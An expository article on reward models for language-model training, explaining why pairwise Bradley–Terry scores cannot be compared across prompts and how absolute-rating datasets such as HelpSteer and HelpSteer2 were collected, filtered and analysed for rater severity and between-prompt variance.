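# Absolute-rating and anchored reward models, and whether their scores can be compared across prompts

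## Why pairwise reward scores cannot be compared across prompts

A reward model maps a prompt and a response to a single score meant to measure how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a large language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-n sampling, developers sample several responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Developers also filter training data by score and set thresholds below which a system withholds an answer or hands the prompt to a stronger model.

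Most reward models start as language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a small linear layer, called the head, turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the quality of an open-ended answer has many dimensions, and that scoring each by hand would be onerous. Developers therefore typically use pairwise training, in which annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt and the model infers an overall notion of quality from their choices.

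Pairwise reward scores rank responses to the same prompt but, because of the loss function, not necessarily responses to different prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset of human-rated responses, that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response scoring 2 on another.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard loss comes from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Each competitor i has a strength p_i greater than zero, and the probability that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as p_i = e^(r_i), with r_i an ordinary number that can be negative, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

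P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each side a 50 percent chance. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, two points 88 percent and three points 95 percent.

In a reward model the competitors are two responses to a prompt x. Call the one the annotator chose y_c and the one the annotator rejected y_r. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity small, on average, over all the annotated pairs:

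L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ).

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two points below.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward-model datasets with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of different language models. One such arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million votes, and each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response is compared with only one other response, once, so N responses supply only N/2 comparisons.

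Whether scores are comparable depends less on the number of comparisons than on which items are compared. In an arena, chains of matches link every competitor to every other, so the votes determine all the scores up to one shared constant. A pairwise reward dataset compares responses only within the same prompt, so it determines the scores for each prompt up to a separate constant.

### The prompt offset

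Two lines of algebra make this exact. Take any reward model r and any function c of the prompt alone, and define a second reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then for every training pair

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = [r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)]
= r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot determine the constant c(x), called the prompt offset, because the two losses are equal on every pair. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified.

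None of this is a recent discovery. The result appears as a numbered proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper behind a popular method for training language models on preferences without a separate reward model, already treats it as a well-known gap. The same paper contains a second result, which helps explain why the gap has caused so little trouble. RLHF usually maximises the expected score minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. The best possible language model under that objective is

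π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), which cancels. Two reward models that differ only by prompt offsets thus lead to the same optimal language model.

That statement concerns only the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* also notes that the estimates that steer training can become very noisy without some correction for the general level of scores on each prompt. This noise makes training less efficient but doesn't change the optimum, and practitioners can reduce it by subtracting a baseline.

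### Pooled selection

The offset matters once a single decision involves several prompts. The simplest case is pooled selection, which means scoring all the responses to many prompts, pooling them, and keeping the highest-scoring fraction. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) evaluates reward models on this decision because people who filter training data make it routinely.

Suppose prompt A asks for the capital of Australia and prompt B asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Each prompt has two responses, and a filter keeps the two highest-scoring of the four. The right-hand column shows the scores after adding 4 to both responses to prompt B.

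| Response | Original score | Score with offset |
|---|---|---|
| A1: "Canberra" | 2.0 (kept) | 2.0 |
| A2: "Sydney" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1: complete proof | 1.0 (kept) | 5.0 (kept) |
| B2: proof with a fatal gap | −1.0 | 3.0 (kept) |

The filter keeps the two correct responses when it uses the original scores, but with the offset it keeps the broken proof and discards "Canberra". The score gaps are the same in both columns, 1.5 points on prompt A and 2 points on prompt B, so the Bradley–Terry losses (0.20 and 0.13) are also the same. So is within-prompt accuracy, which is how often a reward model orders two responses to the same prompt as the labels do. Most reward model benchmarks measure only this accuracy, so the two scorers would get identical results on them.

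An offset changes how many of a prompt's responses are kept, but not which of them is chosen first. Here prompt A drops from one kept response to none, and prompt B rises from one to two. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that the resulting change in the kept set's average quality equals the fraction of the set that the offset replaces, times the difference in average quality between the responses that enter and those that leave.

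Lambert's textbook has a larger example, with five prompts and four responses to each. Selecting the best response to each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Selecting the best five responses overall gives two for the third prompt (scores 0.9 and 0.7) and none for the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6. Adding 0.2 to all the fifth prompt's scores would raise its best response to 0.8 and put it in the top five. If the scores came from pairwise training, whether the fifth prompt appears in the training set depends on an offset that the comparisons did not determine.

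### Order, zero and unit

"Comparable across prompts" can mean more than one thing, and different uses require different kinds of comparability. Economists and philosophers distinguished several kinds when they tried to add up or compare the welfare of different people while knowing only what each person prefers. The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* apply almost word for word if prompts replace people.

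Scores have a common *order* if a higher score means a better response, even when the responses answer different prompts. Stretching or squeezing the scale preserves this order if the change is the same for every prompt. Scores have a common *zero* if the same score marks "acceptable" on every prompt. The stretching can then differ between prompts, as long as the score for "acceptable" stays fixed. Scores have a common *unit* if a one-point gap means the same improvement on every prompt. This allows a different offset for each prompt, but the scale factor must be the same for all of them.

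Scores can have a common zero across prompts without having a common order. If two responses to different prompts score 1 and 3, both are acceptable, but the second need not be better. A common order nearly guarantees a common zero, because the threshold for acceptable quality must then be the same score on every prompt, although finding that score requires labels. A common unit guarantees neither a common zero nor a common order.

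| Use | What it needs | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on one prompt | nothing across prompts | none |
| Comparing two models' average scores on the same prompts | unit | cancels |
| Pooled selection | order | changes the kept set |
| One fixed threshold for all prompts | zero | changes which responses pass |
| Comparing averages over different sets of prompts | unit and a common offset | changes the result |

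The first row shows why pairwise training has worked so well. Sun and colleagues stress that a reward model only needs to put n responses in the right order to pick the best one, and any increasing function of the true quality does that.

Average reward scores can be used to compare two language models that answer the same prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt raises both averages equally, just as adding a constant to one person's welfare equally raises the total welfare under two policies. If the models answer different prompts, these constants no longer cancel, and one model may look better merely because its prompts have higher constants.

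Setting a threshold requires a fixed zero point, which pairwise scores lack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities when they are used for routing prompts between models or for safety gating. This is sound advice, but a single calibration curve shifts the zero point by the same amount for every prompt. The probabilities can therefore be right on average while the threshold is too strict for one kind of prompt and too lax for another.

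### What one point measures

On the formal definition, pairwise training does supply a common unit. The loss leaves c(x) free, but it does not leave the scale free: doubling every gap would change the predicted probabilities and hence the loss. The trouble is what the unit measures. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap gives

r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = log( P / (1 − P) ),

with P the probability that an annotator prefers y_c. One point multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7. It is an amount of agreement among annotators, and agreement is not the same as improvement. Suppose 95 percent of annotators prefer a correct sum without a spelling mistake to the same sum with one. The gap is 2.9 points. Suppose 60 percent prefer sound medical advice to advice that is subtly dangerous, because the danger is hard to spot. The gap is 0.4 points, though far more is at stake.

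Sun and colleagues state the assumptions under which the gap reflects quality. Every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows the same standard logistic distribution on every prompt. The gap then equals the difference in utility. If the biases spread twice as widely on poems as on arithmetic, the same difference in utility produces half the gap on poems. The gap also depends on the shape of the distribution. With a standard normal distribution instead of the logistic, an 88 percent preference corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 points instead of 2.

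In practice, most pairs have only one label, so the data don't directly measure the odds for any particular pair. On a single label, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two scores grows. The gaps stay at sensible sizes because similar pairs elsewhere in the data have opposite labels and because training stops early. Lambert reports that one pass over the data is the most common practice.

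### What "equally good" could mean

Asking for the right offset presupposes that there is one. Take "Canberra" and the complete proof about primes again. Which is the better response?

Whether a correct proof is better than the correct answer "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital depends on the standard used to compare them. If the standard is how fully each response does what its prompt asked, they tie. If it is how much the user gains, the proof wins easily, since anyone can look up a capital in seconds, and even a proof with a small, repairable gap might beat "Canberra". If it is how likely a reviewer is to accept the response, "Canberra" probably wins, because almost every reviewer will pass it while a few will have trouble with a step in the proof.

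Annotators can work with at least the first of these readings. For *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), they saw two different instructions, each with its own response, and judged whether response A answered instruction A better than response B answered instruction B, or chose a tie. The example in their guidelines pairs two summarisation tasks, where the question feels natural. It is harder to know how an annotator would compare an answer naming a capital with a proof. Comparisons across prompts give information about the offsets and link the scores of different prompts, because adding an offset c(x) to each score changes r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) by c(x₁) − c(x₂) instead of cancelling. Sun and colleagues also see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to responses that share a prompt.

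The degree-of-fulfilment reading has a problem that is discussed in the literature on welfare. One can compare people's welfare by placing each person on a scale from their least to their most preferred outcome. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a modest person living on cheap food may then count as just as well off as someone whom only caviar satisfies, and it is not obvious that this is fair. Likewise, a scale of fulfilment gives the same top score to a response that fully satisfies a trivial request and one that fully satisfies a demanding request. This seems fine for checking whether a model follows instructions, but it may not be for choosing training examples that are meant to teach the model something. A safety gate needs little more than the probability that a response is acceptable. No dataset can settle which of these a score should measure, so whoever writes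 the rating guidelines decides it, knowingly or not.

### An unidentified offset is not a random one

Adding a constant to every score on a prompt does not change the pairwise loss, so the loss does not determine which offset a trained network ends up with. Pairwise scores on different prompts are still related, because the same parameters produce all of them and the network cannot have an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

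In a simplified case, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the response, w · h(x, y), and training changes only the weights w. Each pair changes the weights in proportion to h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r), the difference between the two responses' features. Suppose one feature marks refusals, and training learns a negative weight for it from prompts where one response refuses and the other helps. That weight applies to every prompt, so when both responses refuse, both get low scores. Comparisons on other prompts have then given this prompt a sensible general score level. But if a feature is always identical for the two responses, such as the length of the prompt, the difference is zero on every pair and its weight keeps its initial value. Real training changes the whole network, so the separation is less clean, but a prompt's general score level can still reflect both comparisons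 on other prompts and the network's initial values.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether the offsets can be predicted from the prompt. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the scores that pairwise-trained reward models gave them. They then fitted a linear model to predict this average from a numerical representation of the prompt alone. If the offsets were arbitrary noise, the prediction should largely fail. For one of the reward models, it explained between 46 and 59 percent of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses. Within mathematics alone, it explained 19 to 34 percent, so differences between subject areas account for some of the predictability, but not all of it.

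They speculate that the network may learn a single scale because this is the easiest way to generalise from training data with many prompts and few responses to each. They also speculate that refusals may contribute, since annotators may mark them down whatever the prompt.

A predictable offset is not necessarily correct, however. An offset that lowered the scores on every long prompt would be just as easy to predict as one that followed quality. The average score on a prompt reflects both the offset and the real quality of the responses, so a language model that is worse at coding than at chat should get lower averages on coding prompts even on a perfect scale. The selection experiments of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski suggest that the general level of the scores does contain useful information about quality, but pairwise training does not guarantee this. A loss that compares each score with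 a rating penalises a wrong offset directly, but it requires someone to collect the ratings first.

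## Collecting absolute ratings

An absolute rating is a label that an annotator gives to one response on a fixed scale, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. Anyone collecting ratings must decide what annotators rate, what each number means, whether they see a response alone or beside another, how many annotators rate it, and which ratings to discard. Each decision affects whether a 3 on one prompt means the same as a 3 on another. Two public NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, use the same 0-to-4 scale for helpfulness but differ in nearly everything else, so they are useful to compare.

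### What annotators rate

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) wanted to know what makes a response helpful, not only which response people prefer. Their annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness is the overall rating, and the other four together account for 73 percent of its variance. Correctness correlates most strongly with it, at 0.85 in HelpSteer and 0.94 in HelpSteer2, while verbosity correlates at only 0.26 and 0.06. A helpfulness rating in HelpSteer2 is therefore very nearly a rating of how accurate and complete the response is.

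The choice of prompts also matters, because ratings provide direct evidence about score levels only for the kinds of prompt that people rated. HelpSteer has about 10,000 single-turn prompts. The annotation company Scale AI wrote roughly half, and templates supplied the rest, with extra weight on tasks such as summarising, rewriting and extracting facts from a supplied text. More than 95 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. HelpSteer2's annotators had no programming expertise, so Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts containing code and told the annotators to skip any remaining task that required programming knowledge. HelpSteer2 therefore gives a reward model no direct evidence of how good a typical answer to a coding prompt is.

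### What each number stands for

In the HelpSteer guidelines, a helpfulness of 4 means the response is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". A response rated 3 has some room for improvement, and one rated 2 gives the user some help but "misses the overall goal of the user's query/input". A response rated 1 is useful only in a small way, and one rated 0 misses the point entirely.

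All five levels of the helpfulness scale refer to what the user wanted. This is the standard of fulfilment from the previous section, under which "Canberra" and the complete proof about primes both earn a 4. The verbosity scale also depends on the prompt, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings if only one answers a yes-or-no question. The complexity scale is the same for every prompt, running from language a child can follow to the professional language of a lawyer or scientist. Complexity ratings should therefore differ a great deal between a prompt about tax law and one about breakfast, while helpfulness ratings should differ only if models handle one prompt better than the other.

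Worked examples help annotators apply the levels. In one HelpSteer example, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. A response that copies the passage's first sentence gets 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence, while two responses that summarize the passage get 4 for both.

Even careful descriptions don't cover every case. Some prompts need internet access that the model lacks, and under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, annotators should rate a response that admits this above one that makes up facts. This rule ranks the two responses but doesn't determine what rating either should get. One annotator might give the honest response a 1 because the user got nothing, and another might give it a 4 because no better response was possible. Both would be following the rule, but they would disagree by three points about the general quality of responses to that prompt, which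 absolute ratings should measure and comparisons can't.

### One response at a time, or two

According to the HelpSteer paper, annotators rated each response independently of the others, partly to reduce annotation costs. Rating n responses to a prompt takes n ratings, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Four responses need 4 ratings or 6 comparisons, and ten need 10 or 45. These figures overstate the saving, because n − 1 comparisons are enough to link all n responses in a chain.

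For HelpSteer2, the same annotator rated two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues had found in an initial analysis that this gave better-calibrated scores, meaning that a much better response also got a much higher score. This method also discouraged careless rating and made checking easier.

This kind of calibration concerns the gap between the two responses, not their level. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, the prompt asks a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph on a pop song contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3, although both get full marks for correctness. An annotator who saw only the longer response might well have given it a 4, but next to the one-word answer, its extra words look like a fault. To the extent that annotators rate this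 way, their ratings contain the same information as a comparison and are little help in comparing responses across prompts.

### How many raters, and which ratings to keep

HelpSteer has one rating per response, given by one of about 200 annotators in the United States who had passed a training course and a test on 35 sample responses. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, and at least three rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most and published their rounded mean as the label.

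Suppose the first three annotators give 0, 3 and 4, and the two extra annotators give 1 and 3. The three closest ratings are 3, 3 and 4, so the label is 3. The mean of all five is 2.2, which would have made the label 2. Whether 3 is the better label depends on whether the two low raters were careless or had noticed an error the others missed.

Scale AI then removed the ratings of annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest. Wang and colleagues dropped a prompt entirely if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either of its responses spanned more than 2 points, which removed about 10 percent of the samples. Over the whole project, filtering excluded about half of all annotations.

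To measure agreement, Wang and colleagues used quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa,

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance,

where D_observed is the average squared difference between two annotators' ratings of the same response and D_chance is what that average would be if one paired their ratings at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection. It rose to 0.706 after clearer guidance, the removal of distrusted annotators and the choice of the three closest ratings, and to 0.791 after the final filter. For coherence it rose from 0.169 to only 0.428.

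Part of this rise comes from the filtering itself, since discarding ratings that disagree raises agreement even if the raters judge no better. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 rater, which is the fraction of the variance in ratings that reflects differences between responses rather than who happened to rate them. It was 0.48 over all the raters and 0.78 over the three kept for each response. Two new annotators would probably agree less than the final kappa suggests. The filters also remove the prompts on which people disagree most, which may be those where a common standard is hardest to apply.

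| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated responses | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Responses per prompt | up to four, all from one 43-billion-parameter model | two, always from different sources |
| Annotators | about 200 | about 1,000 |
| Ratings per response | one | three to five, of which three count |
| Presentation | independent, according to the paper | one after the other |
| Mean helpfulness (standard deviation) | 2.79 (0.98) | 2.87 (1.27) |

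### The between-prompt share

The two protocols produced ratings with almost the same average but a very different structure. To see the difference, split the variance of the ratings into two parts. One part, σ²_between, comes from differences between prompts in the general level of their responses. The other, σ²_within, comes from differences among responses to the same prompt. The between-prompt share is

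share = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

This share also equals the correlation between the ratings of two randomly chosen responses to the same prompt. If the share is zero, knowing that one response got a 4 doesn't help predict the rating of another response to that prompt.

The prompts' average ratings would differ somewhat by chance even if no prompt had better responses than any other, so an estimate has to allow for this. Statisticians call the standard estimate an intraclass correlation. With k responses per prompt, let M_b be k times the variance of the prompt averages and M_w the average variance within a prompt. The estimate is then

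(M_b − M_w) / (M_b + (k − 1) M_w).

Take the six ratings 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 and distribute them over three prompts in two ways.

| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Prompt B | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Prompt C | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| M_b | 4.5 | 2 |
| M_w | 0.33 | 2 |
| Estimated share | 0.86 | 0 |

In the second arrangement the prompt averages are 3, 2 and 1, but the estimate is still zero. Responses to the same prompt differ by two points, and that much variation is enough to produce averages this far apart by chance. The estimate is negative when the averages are closer together than expected by chance.

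Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated the share of variation in helpfulness ratings that lies between prompts. On HelpSteer it is about a quarter, at 0.26 for the 378 validation prompts with four rated responses (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.33) and 0.24 for 7,485 training prompts. On HelpSteer2 it is almost none, at −0.01 for 519 validation prompts (−0.11 to 0.10) and 0.02 for 10,160 training prompts (−0.01 to 0.04).

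A reward model therefore tends to learn different prompt offsets from the two datasets. Training on HelpSteer's ratings favours a higher overall score level on some prompts than on others, while training on HelpSteer2's favours about the same level on every prompt.

### Why the shares differ

Combining the shares with the standard deviations shows which part of the variance changed. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings have a variance of about 0.96, roughly 0.24 between prompts and 0.72 within them. HelpSteer2's have a variance of about 1.61, roughly 0.03 between prompts and 1.58 within them. So the variance within prompts more than doubled, and the variance between them almost disappeared. If only the variance within prompts had changed, the between-prompt share would have fallen only to about 0.13, well outside the interval for the training prompts.

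A contrast effect is one possible explanation. An annotator who rates two responses in a row may exaggerate the difference between them, raising one score and lowering the other, which moves variance from between prompts to within them. But if annotators judged each response purely against its partner, every pair would have nearly the same average and the estimated share would approach −1. A share near zero would need a partial contrast effect that happens to cancel a real difference between prompts.

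The sources of the responses also changed. All HelpSteer responses come from one model, so if that model cannot do a task, all four of its responses tend to fail and get low ratings. HelpSteer2 pairs responses from two different sources, drawn from three generations of NVIDIA models (8 to 340 billion parameters), the open model Mixtral and human writers. One model's weakness on a prompt then shows up as a gap between the two responses. This change would shift variance from between prompts to within them, as observed, even if annotators rated perfectly.

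A third possibility is that the responses to HelpSteer2's prompts do not differ much in overall quality from prompt to prompt. The prompts are mostly everyday conversation, without the code and with fewer of the long documents found in HelpSteer, and stronger models wrote the responses. Helpfulness barely correlates with prompt length (−0.08) or the number of turns (−0.05). But Wang and colleagues deliberately sampled prompts across five levels of complexity and gave the highest level double weight, and the hardest prompts probably got worse responses than the easiest.

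Ratings also reflect rater severity, a rater's tendency to give lower or higher ratings than others for the same quality. Its effect depends on whether one HelpSteer annotator rated all four responses to a prompt, and the published descriptions do not settle this. The HelpSteer paper claims that annotators rated responses independently, but it also reproduces instructions telling them to expect a prompt and "a variable number of outputs" to rate. Wang and colleagues went from four responses to two for HelpSteer2, citing annotators' cognitive load, which makes most sense if one person had been rating all four.

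If one person rated all four responses to a prompt, a severe rater would lower all of that prompt's scores and a lenient one would raise them, which would look just like a difference in quality between prompts. If raters' severity varied with a standard deviation of half a point, which is not much on a scale from 0 to 4, the resulting variance of 0.25 would be enough to produce HelpSteer's entire between-prompt variance.

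The same assumption would also explain most of the drop. Averaging three raters cuts the variance due to severity to a third, about 0.08, which is a share of only 0.05 of HelpSteer2's larger total variance. Removing the raters and ratings furthest from the rest would lower that share further.

If four different people rated the four responses, differences in severity instead add noise within each prompt, and the share for quality itself is higher than 0.26. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated noise-corrected shares of 0.32 to 0.55 for HelpSteer, using reliabilities from HelpSteer2 because HelpSteer has only one rating per response. Their correction assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent. If one annotator rated all four responses, the errors are not independent and the correction moves the share in the wrong direction.

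The existing data cannot separate these explanations because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge, the response sources, raters and protocol all changed at once. To isolate contrast, annotators could rate HelpSteer2's responses again, each seeing at most one response per prompt. If contrast had been hiding real differences between prompts, the share should rise. Severity could not cause such a rise, because the two responses to a prompt would have different raters.

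Until someone runs it, neither share shows whether the ratings are comparable across prompts. HelpSteer2's near-zero share could mean that its responses were equally good on every prompt, or that contrast erased the differences. HelpSteer's share could reflect real differences in quality, differences in temperament among its 200 annotators, or both.

### Ratings and comparisons

Ratings also imply comparisons, so a response rated 5 should beat one rated 4 when an annotator compares them directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Human annotators and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that flipped with the order counted as "equal".

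In the paper's detailed results, the two methods disagreed on 59.4 percent of pairs for humans and 58 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo (the introduction swaps the two figures). In most of the disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other did not.

| Outcome | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but one response preferred | 27.5% | 29.7% |
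| Different ratings, but "equal" when compared | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Outright reversals are the smallest group. Among the pairs where both methods picked a winner, though, the winners differed 34 percent of the time for humans and 38 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, unrelated to the method. Bansal and colleagues also checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the human ratings and human comparisons in the table above agree 63.1 percent of the time. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a majority vote is less noisy than a single judgment, but they suggest that switching from ratings to comparisons changes the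 verdict about as much as switching annotators does.

Bansal and colleagues believe that annotators also attend to different qualities when rating responses than when comparing them. In one pair, annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the dense response down for its density and for not following the instructions. In their abstract, however, they report the opposite tendency, that density helps a response in ratings and accuracy helps it in comparisons, so the direction of any general effect is unclear. They also found that the two responses tend to be closer in quality when ratings and comparisons disagree.

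The choice between ratings and comparisons can still change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with an older OpenAI model's responses, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1 percent of the time, the rating-trained model's 39.2 percent, and randomly chosen responses 33.9 percent. When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model's picks improved on the random ones by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's by 5.

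Ratings and comparisons agree far more closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which adds comparisons to the HelpSteer2 responses. After rating both responses, annotators stated how much better one was, from "slightly better" to "much better". They could not choose a tie but could mark both responses invalid. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the final preference is the rounded mean of the three most similar judgments. This preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings.

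Reversals are also rare. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted 6,667 training pairs with a clear preference. The preferred response had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494 of them, the same rating in 1,052 and a lower rating in 121. Excluding ties, preferences and ratings disagreed in about 2 percent of pairs, compared with 34 percent for the human annotators of Bansal and colleagues.

The gap between 2 and 34 percent doesn't show that HelpSteer2's annotators were that much better, because they made both judgments in one sitting, and someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Averaging and filtering removed much of the remaining noise. Choosing similar judgments and dropping contested pairs raised the annotators' agreement on preferences from a moderate 0.489 to 0.878, measured by the same kappa as before. The correlation of 0.90 measures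 how well filtered ratings match filtered comparisons made by the same people at the same time, which is a much easier test than the one Bansal and colleagues set.

Equal ratings did not always mean equal quality, even under these conditions. In 45.5 percent of the pairs with the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still had an overall preference. About 27 percent of HelpSteer2's pairs have equal ratings, so the annotators preferred one response in roughly one pair in eight even though the ratings were tied. Some of these ties occur because the scale has only five levels, and others because of rounding, since ratings of 3, 3 and 3 and ratings of 3, 3 and 4 both become a 3. In 7.4 percent of pairs, the annotators had no overall preference despite a difference of at least one point in the ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute this to annotators' opposing preferences averaging out.

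## Correcting for differences in how raters use the scale

A rating of 2 may come from a mediocre response or from a harsh rater. The effects of some differences between raters average out with enough data, but others shift every rating on a prompt, which is the same problem as the prompt offset that absolute ratings were meant to remove. Which happens depends mainly on how a project assigns raters to prompts.

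### From quality to a rating

Let q be the quality of a response, measured from the middle of the scale so that 0 is average. Rater j forms an impression

z = b_j · q − a_j + e.

Here a_j is the rater's severity, b_j is the rater's spread (how strongly the rater reacts to differences in quality), and e is noise, meaning anything that would change if the same rater rated the response again on another day. The rater then turns the impression into a category. On a scale from 0 to 4, four thresholds separate the five categories, and the rating is the number of thresholds the impression exceeds. A good/bad label works the same way with a single threshold.

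The table shows how four raters would rate three responses if there were no noise. The first three raters have thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The last rater dislikes extreme ratings, so their outer two thresholds are instead −2.5 and 2.5.

| Rater | q = −1 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (severity 0, spread 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Severe (severity 1) | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Wide spread (spread 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
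| Avoids the ends | 1 | 3 | 3 |

All four raters agree that the first response is the worst. But the middle response gets a 2, a 3 or a 4 depending on the rater, and two of the raters give the two better responses the same rating.

Seeing several responses on the screen together can create a contrast effect that distorts every rater's scores in the same way. If annotators shift their standard partway towards the average quality q̄ of the responses they see for a prompt, they rate a response of quality q as q − κ·q̄, with κ between 0 and 1. Gaps between responses to the same prompt stay the same, but differences between prompts' average ratings are multiplied by 1 − κ. If κ is 0.5, two prompts whose responses differ by two points on average appear to differ by only one. Correcting for rater severity doesn't remove this effect, but showing one response at a time prevents it.

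Raters may also all shift their standard with the prompt. An annotator may give a flawed attempt at a very hard proof a 3 because the question is hard, and give an equally flawed answer to an easy question a 1. If q is the response's quality and g(x) is the standard that raters apply to prompt x, which is lower when they make allowances, then they are rating q − g(x). Annotators who all make the same allowance will agree perfectly.

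### When severity averages out

Leaving out spread, rounding and the influence of neighbouring responses, the rating that rater j gives is

y = q − g(x) − a_j + e.

Suppose first that the project assigns raters to prompts at random. A response's average rating, taken over all the raters who might have received it, is q − g(x) − ā, where ā is the average severity of the whole workforce. Because ā is the same for every prompt, it shifts all scores equally and doesn't affect comparisons. Each rater's departure from ā acts as noise. If severity has a standard deviation of half a point, one rating is typically off by half a point, but the average of 100 ratings from independently drawn raters is off by about 0.05. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts does this averaging as it trains.

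The argument still holds if each rater converts quality into ratings by any increasing function f_j, rather than by subtracting a fixed severity. With random assignment, the expected rating is the average of these functions, which is also increasing and is the same for every prompt. Expected ratings therefore have a common order across prompts, in the sense defined earlier, as long as g(x) does not vary. They may not have a common unit, because the average function can be steeper in some parts of the scale than in others.

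Now suppose that each domain or language has its own raters. The expected rating becomes q − g(x) − ā_pool(x), where the last term is the average severity of the team that handles prompts like x. If the Korean team is half a point harsher than the English team, this term lowers the expected rating on every Korean prompt by half a point relative to English prompts, which is a prompt offset. More ratings from the same teams would only estimate the wrong level more precisely. A reward model can easily learn the offset because it can identify a prompt's language from the text.

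Separate teams of raters are often unavoidable, since someone who cannot read Korean cannot rate Korean responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons this way for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and those who rated science or coding needed degrees or work experience. A second company, Translated, supplied the annotators for 13 languages other than English. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better" than the other, while the most common overall result in the multilingual part was close to no preference.

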